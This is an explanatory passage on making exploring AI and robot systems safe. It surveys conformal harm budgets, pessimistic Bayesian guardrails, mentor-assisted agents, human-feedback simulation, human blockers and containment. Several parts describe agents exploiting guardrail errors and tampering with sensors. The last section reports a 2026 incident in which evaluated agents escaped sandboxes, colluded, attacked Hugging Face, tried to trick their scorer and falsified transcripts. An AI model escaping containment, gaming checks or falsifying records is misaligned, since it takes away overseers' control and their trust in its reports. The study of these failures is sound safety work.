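*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, a method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the margin function. In return, the designers must accept some harmful trials. They choose a target rate α above zero, and SAFE-BOCP keeps the share of harmful trials at or below α.

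SAFE-BOCP does this by changing the confidence multiplier in response to harm. After each trial, it updates a running score:

new score = old score + η(e − α′)

Here e is 1 if the trial was harmful and 0 if it was safe, η controls the size of each adjustment, and α′ is a working target slightly below α. The method then sets the multiplier β so that the share of a normal distribution within β standard deviations of its mean equals the score. A score of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.67, and a score of 0.954 gives about 2. At a score of 1 or more, the multiplier is infinite, so the system can use only its safe seed.

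Suppose the designers allow harm in 5 per cent of 1,000 trials, set η to 0.1 and start with a score of 0.5. The working target is then 4.4 per cent. Each harmful trial raises the score by 0.096, and each safe one lowers it by 0.0044. Six harmful trials in a row would raise the score to 1.07 and confine the system to its safe seed for the next 17 trials.

This rule limits the total number of harms, however inaccurate the Gaussian process is. The score cannot exceed 1.096, because no harm is possible once it reaches 1. It can rise by at most 0.596 over the whole run, so there can be about 6 harms beyond the 44 that the working target allows. The total is at most 50, or 5 per cent of 1,000.

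The guarantee still depends on the safe seed and on the system being able to tell after every trial whether harm occurred. If the safety measurements are noisy, Zhang and colleagues make the method more cautious and guarantee the target only with a chosen probability. This requires a known limit on how often the noise makes an action look safer than it is.

The method also becomes less cautious after a run of safe trials. If the arm started with a score of 0.5 and its predictions stayed the same, 27 safe trials would lower the multiplier to just under 0.5. Speed D would then pass, with an estimated 31 per cent probability of harm. The method thus uses harmful trials to adjust its level of caution.

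Allowing a set rate of harm can be reasonable when the harm is limited and the system can continue afterwards. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company testing candidate drugs, which wants to limit how many turn out to have side effects. A 5 per cent target makes little sense for a robot that a single crash would destroy, because the guarantee assumes that the run can continue after a harm.

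### Treating unfamiliar states as dangerous

Robots that learn from images often have no measured margin for these methods to use. One alternative is to treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware latent safety filters for avoiding out-of-distribution failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that checks proposed actions with a world model and steers the robot away from known hazards and from states where the model's predictions are unreliable.

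The filter relies on disagreement between predictions to reveal when the world model is unreliable. Berger and colleagues list it among the methods that use disagreement in latent models. They did not test the filter, but their results suggest where it could fail. Disagreement identified unfamiliar states at the start of an imagined run, so a filter that checks one step ahead and receives a new image after every action has a useful signal. A filter that looks many steps ahead without new images may miss a hazard, because the prediction may have drifted back to a familiar state, where the networks agree, by the time the imagined robot should reach the hazard.

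## Rejecting an action when any plausible theory predicts harm

One approach rejects an action if any plausible theory of how the world works predicts that harm is too likely. ActSafe similarly rejects a policy if any plausible model predicts that it will exceed the safety limit. This differs from a filter that treats disagreement between models as dangerous regardless of what they disagree about.

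Averaging over the theories can hide the danger. Suppose ten theories explain the data equally well. Nine give an action no chance of harm, and the tenth gives it a 50 per cent chance. The average is 5 per cent, so a rule that rejects actions with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm would allow it. The 5 per cent estimate could be well calibrated over many such cases, but if the tenth theory is true, this action is ten times as dangerous as estimated.

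In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote fails if that person is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than the correct one. Deciding which theories to include is difficult, because someone can always invent one in which a given action ends in disaster.

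### Which theories count as plausible

A theory's posterior is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory. For data drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. They then use the probability of harm from the theory with the highest product. In the example, that is the tenth theory, because the product is zero for the other nine.

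With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Another theory can then match or exceed its product of posterior and harm probability only by predicting at least as much harm, so the chosen estimate is never too low. The proof does not specify how much data is enough. It also does not cover a system that explores, because such a system chooses each action based on earlier results, so its data are not independent.

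For that case, Bengio and colleagues define a set of plausible theories. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

Here α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. A small α keeps many theories, while an α of 1 keeps only the most probable one. The danger estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. Suppose there are five theories:

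| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 10% |

With α at 0.02, the set contains the first four theories and the estimate is 60 per cent. Raising α to 0.05 removes the fourth theory and lowers the estimate to 5 per cent. With α at 0.2, only two theories remain and the estimate is 2 per cent, which is below the weighted average of 4.1 per cent over all five. A rule meant to be pessimistic can therefore give a lower estimate than the average if it keeps too few theories.

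### Why the true theory stays in the set

The main result, Proposition 4.5, applies if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, where δ is the failure probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. This number rises when the data make the true theory look less likely, but it never rises on average. Suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory says it lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and both theories start with a probability of one half. The number starts at 2. Heads would lower the true theory's posterior to 0.357 and raise the number to 2.8, while tails would raise the posterior to 0.833 and lower the number to 1.2. Both results are equally likely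 because the coin is fair, so the average is still 2.

If a positive quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. If a share price behaved this way but broke that limit, investors could profit on average by buying at the start and selling once the price reached that level. The inverse of the true theory's posterior is such a quantity, so the probability that the posterior never falls below δ times its prior is at least 1 − δ. If the prior is 10 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, that floor is 0.5 per cent. While the posterior stays at or above the floor, any α below 0.005 keeps the true theory in the set, because the running total never exceeds 1.

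The argument fails if the true theory has a prior of zero. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two biased ones. If heads has a probability of 60 per cent under one theory and 40 per cent under the other, 20 more heads than tails makes the first theory about 3,300 times as probable as the second, and 20 more tails than heads does the reverse. Differences of that size are common after 400 tosses, so the system keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

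### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features counted, and an option's average reward was the number of those features it had. Actual rewards varied around this average with a standard deviation of 1. All 1,024 possible lists were equally probable at the start.

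If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which the paper counts as a death. The limit was the average reward that the best of the ten options would have in a typical episode. Options with higher average rewards were therefore more dangerous, just as pursuing profit can conflict with safety. The agent favoured options with higher expected rewards and could make up to 25 choices per episode. An episode also ended if the guardrail, the rule that screens actions, rejected all ten options.

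The team compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One was given the true theory, one averaged over all the theories, one used the product rule even though the data were not independent, and one used the set of plausible theories. Each rejected an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeded the harm threshold C.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Near zero when C was small, high when C was 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
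| Average | Zero when C was small, frequent when C was larger | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Product rule | Low | Low |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Low | Low, because it rejected almost every option |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower because of early deaths |

Even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when C was 0.1, because 25 choices with a 10 per cent risk each give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

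With intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed much like averaging, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Pessimism therefore had no clear advantage at the settings that left the agent room to act. Those settings also had no useful guarantee, because with a prior of 1/1,024 for each list, a failure probability of 5 per cent requires α to be below about 0.00005, where the guardrail rejects almost everything.

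In a further test, an agent chose options at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, to let the team compare the plausible set's estimates with the true probabilities of harm. With a high α, which keeps few theories and makes the guardrail lenient, the estimates were too high more often than the proof requires. These overestimates came from less dangerous options, while the estimates for options with a true harm probability of 50 per cent were usually too low.

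This is a serious failure, and a summary figure would not reveal it. Suppose a sample has 90 harmless options and ten dangerous ones. A guardrail that underestimates the danger of eight of the dangerous options and overestimates it for all the others still gives estimates that are too high 92 per cent of the time. The failure in the experiment probably arose because highly dangerous options were unusual. A typical option had only 2.5 features that counted, so a theory that was plausible after a few observations would tend to make an exceptional option look ordinary. Developers who use a lenient cut-off need to check the guardrail's estimates for dangerous actions separately.

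### Too much caution and too many theories

A strict cut-off, by contrast, can forbid harmless actions. Suppose one theory agrees with the true theory about everything before next Tuesday but predicts that running the robot arm at speed B that day will break it. No data collected before Tuesday can make this theory less probable relative to the true one, so a guardrail that keeps it will forbid speed B that day. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They leave open how to limit this overcaution, and suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

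The calculations are also difficult. A computer can easily check 1,024 theories, but 100 unknown yes-or-no facts give about 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior, so that most of the computation happens before the system has to decide. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio adds that such estimates can approach the exact posterior with more computing power, even without more data. But the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, because the system has to search for the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. The 2024 paper suggests training networks for this search too, or using partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

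Designers can make the set more likely to include the true theory by considering a very wide range of theories, but this makes the guardrail more cautious because the prior has to be spread across all of them. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. The cut-off α then has to be even smaller, so the set will include almost every theory that the data have not flatly contradicted.

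If the range of theories leaves out the true one, independent data still lead the posterior towards the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth, but a theory can be closest overall and still underestimate a rare harm.

### Loopholes and false records

The agent that proposes actions might learn to find ones whose danger the estimator underestimates. If the posteriors are exact and the true theory is in the set, the bound holds for every action at once, so the agent cannot find such an action by searching. This guarantee does not apply to a neural network that only approximates the bound, and Bengio and colleagues list the problem as unsolved.

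Harm can also go unrecorded. Suppose a sensor measures how far the robot arm overshoots. One theory defines harm as the arm going more than 3 centimetres too far, and another defines it as the sensor reading more than 3 centimetres. While the sensor works, the theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours either. If the arm knocks the sensor aside and then overshoots without the sensor detecting it, the data start to favour the second theory. A system that believed this theory could conclude that blocking the sensor prevents harm.

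The plausible set is a partial remedy. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories until the first recording failure. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. After a failure, that theory can quickly lose probability and drop out of the set, which would end this protection.

### Letting a mentor explore

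Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already applied a similar idea to an agent that seeks rewards. Their agent adds world models to a set, most probable first, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across that set. If the set has three models, the agent prefers a policy with expected rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 to one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, because the first policy's worst case is 0.5 and the second's is 0.1.

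Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe, does the exploring. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It calculates the reward X that the mentor would earn in that world, and compares it with its own best worst-case reward Y. The mentor chooses the action if

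X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number, for example between 0 and 2. If X is 0.7 and Y is 0.4, the mentor takes over with probability 0.15. The mentor also takes over whenever Y is zero. Mentee, the agent described earlier, instead asked for help according to how much information it expected to gain.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a computer could recognise within set limits of time and memory. With probability at least

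1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time itself. Here w is the prior probability of the true model. The constant c compares it with the prior probability of a second model, which is identical until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

As in the example of the two robot arms, no data can distinguish the two models before E happens. The second model therefore keeps its probability relative to the true one, and a high enough β keeps it among the models that the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another action or hands control to the mentor. The designers do not have to define the harm in advance, or even think of it.

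The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make every choice for a long initial period, so that the true model is already probable when the agent takes over. If w rose to 0.9, a β of about 0.99999 would be enough.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. But with enough pessimism, it will almost certainly never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided a computer can identify those actions within the same limits. The agent may therefore never try some actions that are safe and informative.

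The mentor can also cause E, so the theorem rules out a disaster only if the mentor avoids causing it. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. The performance results put no limit on how long the agent may take to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter say that a computer could run the agent only with a very simple set of models.

### LawZero's harm predictor

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Its main project is Scientist AI, a design that he and colleagues set out in 2025. LawZero describes it as a generator of ideas combined with a neutral estimator that checks them. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate aim is to build a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models.

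*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the estimator would compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The system would withhold the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, because the log-odds rise by 1.6. It would not withhold one that raises the probability from 10 to 12 per cent, a larger absolute increase, because the log-odds rise by only 0.2.

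This guardrail averages the probability of harm over all theories instead of using the worst plausible theory. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent if the system withholds an answer. One theory, with a posterior probability of 0.1 per cent, predicts a 50 per cent chance of harm if the system releases the answer, and all the others predict that releasing it would make no difference. The average rises only to 0.15 per cent and the log-odds by 0.4, so the answer passes. A worst-case rule that kept this theory would estimate the danger at 50 per cent.

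The 2026 paper is mainly about whether the estimator itself could become deceptive. Its training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. It also learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that a question about harm concerns what would happen and not what people would say. To bring about a harm that needs many steps, the estimator would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that few possible estimators do this and that training has no reason to favour them. They prove that

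probability of training a dangerous estimator ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where R_shell is the largest share of dangerous estimators at any level of training error before training begins, and C_bad limits how much training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. The team suggests searching for dangerous estimators, which could show that an assumed share is too low but could not establish that it is right.

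LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says that it does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes. The paper also leaves out attempts to trick the estimator with specially written queries, so the loophole problem from 2024 remains open. Many answers that each pass the test could add up to a large risk, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to divide a total risk budget to future work. Their guarantee is relative to the posterior, so the guardrail can miss a hazard that nothing in the data suggests.

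## Simulated trials, human checks and containment

Every danger test described so far can miss a hazard that nothing in the data points to, so designers also need protection that does not depend on the danger estimate. The remaining risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. If 1 permitted action in 10,000 causes 50,000 dollars of damage, the average cost is 5 dollars per action, and halving either factor halves it. Simulated trials and human checks lower the probability, and containment lowers the severity by limiting what an action can affect.

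An extra check helps only with the harmful actions the danger test misses. Suppose the test misses 5 per cent of harmful actions and a human reviewer misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5 per cent of harmful actions get past both. If the reviewer's 10 per cent includes everything the test misses, 5 per cent get past both. A reviewer who saw only the text of Wu and colleagues' commands would miss the same harmful actions as the test, because the harmful function was in a separate file.

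### Asking people about imagined runs

People can often recognise a dangerous situation without anyone experiencing it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this ability in a method called ReQueST. A world model first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions. The system then uses the model to simulate runs, asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains an ensemble of networks to predict the labels. It repeats this until the person is satisfied with the predictions, and only then acts in the real environment.

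The system invents four kinds of run:

- runs on which the networks disagree most, because labels there are likely to change their predictions
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the networks score too highly
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of harm
- runs that differ most from those the person has already labelled

For each kind, it looks for the run τ that maximises

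J(τ) + λ ln p(τ)

J measures how well the run serves its purpose, for example by how much the networks disagree about it. p(τ) is the probability of the run under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is too low, the person may see images that make no sense. If it is too high, the runs stay close to ordinary behaviour and may not show unusual hazards.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner farthest from the trap, so methods that collected human feedback only on real runs got almost no examples of the trap. Reddy and colleagues then moved the starting point to the trap's corner. ReQueST labelled every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. When the agent kept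 its original starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

The test favoured ReQueST in two ways. A program that knew the true rewards stood in for the person, and the researchers wrote the rule for the agent's movement by hand instead of having a model learn it. The system could therefore query any position on the map, including the trap.

ReQueST also treats danger as a penalty instead of a hard limit. On the map, a good step earned 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10, and the predicted reward was the average of these values weighted by their probabilities. A step with a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe and a 95 per cent chance of being good would score 0.45, so the agent would prefer it to a neutral step. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues set the values to 10 for good and −1 for unsafe, to keep the car from driving too cautiously.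 With these values, a step that would otherwise be good could have just under a 91 per cent chance of being unsafe and still score above a neutral one.

### From a flat map to a 3D world

The world model needs data before it can simulate anything, and collecting that data can cause harm. In the car-racing game, the data came from random driving. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, instead paid people to explore a simulated 3D arena while avoiding its hazards. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. It could fall off the edge in one version of the arena, and bump into two blocks that controlled its reward signal in the other.

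Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring, which produced 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds. One contractor spent another eight hours scoring 500 short videos that the world model had generated from random actions. Scoring 200 videos that the system had designed to have very high or very low predicted rewards took another two hours. In total, the work took 170 person-hours.

With the open edge, training ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with ordinary reinforcement learning, which caused more than 900 even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors. Removing the unsafe runs from the data did not significantly change the finished agent's safety. ReQueST's agent collected two apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

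In the version with the blocks, the ordinary agent learned to push them apart, which fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, although it still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version.

Rahtz and colleagues list some conditions that a real task may not meet. Enough people must be able to explore safely, which would be difficult with a helicopter. They must also be able to recognise danger, and it helps if there is some warning before harm occurs. There is no such warning when a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor opens its gripper, because the situation goes from safe to unsafe at once.

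### What a faulty simulator leaves untested

People can label only what the simulator shows them. In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and long runs sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the blocks were not visible in the first image, the model placed them arbitrarily, so the team had the agent start out facing the arena.

The labelling instructions made this problem worse. Contractors gave −10 to any moment near a hazard, but 0 to any moment too blurred to interpret, the same score they gave a view of a bare wall. So the system learned to give a neutral score to situations the simulator could not portray. A designer could score them as dangerous instead, but this would make the system more cautious.

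Asking reviewers more questions cannot reveal hazards that the simulator omits. Suppose a simulator reproduces 90 per cent of the real hazards and reviewers recognise 95 per cent of those they see. They would catch 85.5 per cent of the real hazards, and even perfect reviewers would catch only 90 per cent. The omitted hazards may look safe, especially if imagined runs drift towards familiar states, a tendency Berger and colleagues observed.

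Developers could in principle test a finished agent in the simulator before using it for real. Rahtz and colleagues say that the simulator would have to stay coherent for a whole episode and match reality closely, and that theirs did neither. Their reward model's error on held-out data also did not reliably predict how well the agent would perform. They chose the model's settings by testing agents in the "real" arena, which they note would not be possible for a real-world task. Their count of falls during training covers only the contractors' mistakes, so it excludes any falls in those tests.

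### A person who can block any action

A human overseer can instead watch the system in the real environment and stop it before it does harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents learning three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

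The researchers chose which events counted as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, the player must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, but preventing them in Road Runner was harder.

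| Oversight in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Deaths in a million frames at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker after corrections | 0.0001 | 100 |

The first Blocker worked well early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. The Blocker had probably not learned to recognise deaths in that position. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. This is another case where a search found a safety test's mistakes, this time through random exploration and reward.

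The researchers also tested whether penalties alone would be enough. The agent received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked it, and it never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30 per cent, because it forgot what it had learned about actions it no longer took. The agent stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers halted learning and made it always choose its top-ranked action. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent is learning.

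### How much labour oversight takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours, because the new agent attempted a catastrophe about once in every 166 observations. After it learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching. A safer agent can therefore take much longer to oversee because examples of harm become rarer, as they also do when a danger test works well.

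In Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game in which the player can fall off ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. The researchers estimated that a person would need a year or more to watch that many frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

In these tests, a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment. But in the earlier cart example, an overseer would have to block the acceleration several steps before the cart left the track, when nothing looked wrong yet. Human oversight also requires a task slow enough for a person to react.

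### Asking for help only when uncertain

Saunders and colleagues suggest that overseers could save time by supervising the system only when it reaches unfamiliar situations, but they warn that the rule for calling a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

The 2025 theory of Plaut and colleagues covers learners that ask a mentor for help, even when the learner has no prior knowledge of the environment and the mentor is imperfect. It also considers how much reward the learner earns, while their earlier work dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. Its upper limit on lost reward grows exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For example, if each dimension had ten levels, three dimensions would give 1,000 kinds of situation and ten would give 10 billion, of which the mentor could advise on only a tiny fraction.

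Robotics researchers are trying to automate some of the mentor's work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), people who supervise learning robots usually have to watch the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction themselves. The paper's system gives these jobs to a second agent, which also decides when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. The second agent learns alongside the robot's policy, and if both learn from the same runs, they may both lack experience of the same hazard.

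A system that asks for help only when it is uncertain is also affected by errors in its danger estimate. Suppose the robot arm calls a person only when the estimated probability of harm exceeds 1 per cent. If its standard deviations were half as large as they should be, as in the earlier example, it would not call anyone at speed B. A person who watched every run would not depend on that estimate.

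### What harmless trials can prove

If a system has run for a long time without harm, its designers can calculate how high the harm rate could still be. With a harm rate of p and independent trials, the probability of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Harmless trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
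|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

Showing that the harm rate is below 0.00001 takes about 300,000 trials, all of them harmless. At one trial a minute, day and night, the robot arm would need about 208 days. A single harmful trial would raise the number of trials needed to about 474,000.

A system would also have to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true harm rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 trials without harm. For a 90 per cent chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 3 million.

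Simulated trials are faster than real ones, but they only bound the harm rate in the simulator. That bound applies to the real machine only if the simulator reproduces the machine's hazards.

The calculation also assumes that future trials will be like past ones. For example, all 300,000 harmless trials might have used familiar actions, and the system might then start trying a new kind of action once in every 1,000 trials. If the new kind causes harm 10 per cent of the time, the overall harm rate is at least 0.0001, ten times the limit. If the earlier trials had included the same proportion of new actions, about 30 would have caused harm and the designers would have noticed.

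Exploration keeps introducing new kinds of action. After one harmless trial of a new kind, the exact formula rules out only harm rates above 95 per cent. Any stronger conclusion requires an assumption about how closely the new action resembles familiar ones.

Trials can also stop being comparable when the system changes, as the Road Runner and Pong agents did while they learned. A long safe record for one version of a policy is weak evidence about the next.

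### When the boundary fails

Designers can put a cage around a robot arm, or run a software agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. The danger test can then be wrong without much damage resulting, as long as the boundary holds.

Suppose a harmful action causes 1 unit of harm inside the boundary and 10,000 outside, and the boundary fails for 1 harmful action in 1,000. The average harm is then about 11 units, 10 of which come from the rare failures. Containment has reduced the average harm by a factor of about 900, but nearly all the remaining risk depends on a failure rate that is hard to measure. Showing that this rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 comparable attempts with no failure.

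Such a boundary failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running these models got past the controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' actions in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was to find out how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible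 to solve as intended.

A boundary that would hold against one agent may fail against thousands, because each one gets a chance to find a weakness. If 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, the probability that at least one succeeds is 86 per cent. Once agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can help all the others.

People also had several chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, the staff on duty traced a monitoring alert to an evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the affected system offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet by a different route the next day. OpenAI did not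 connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

The records people use for such checks were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data left out a small share of the activity.

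The incident is strong evidence that designers should not assume a boundary will hold, but it did not test the method of scoring each action for danger and information gain. The agents were trying to pass an evaluation. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers and automatic review that it uses in its products. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR did not set out to verify the report's claims.
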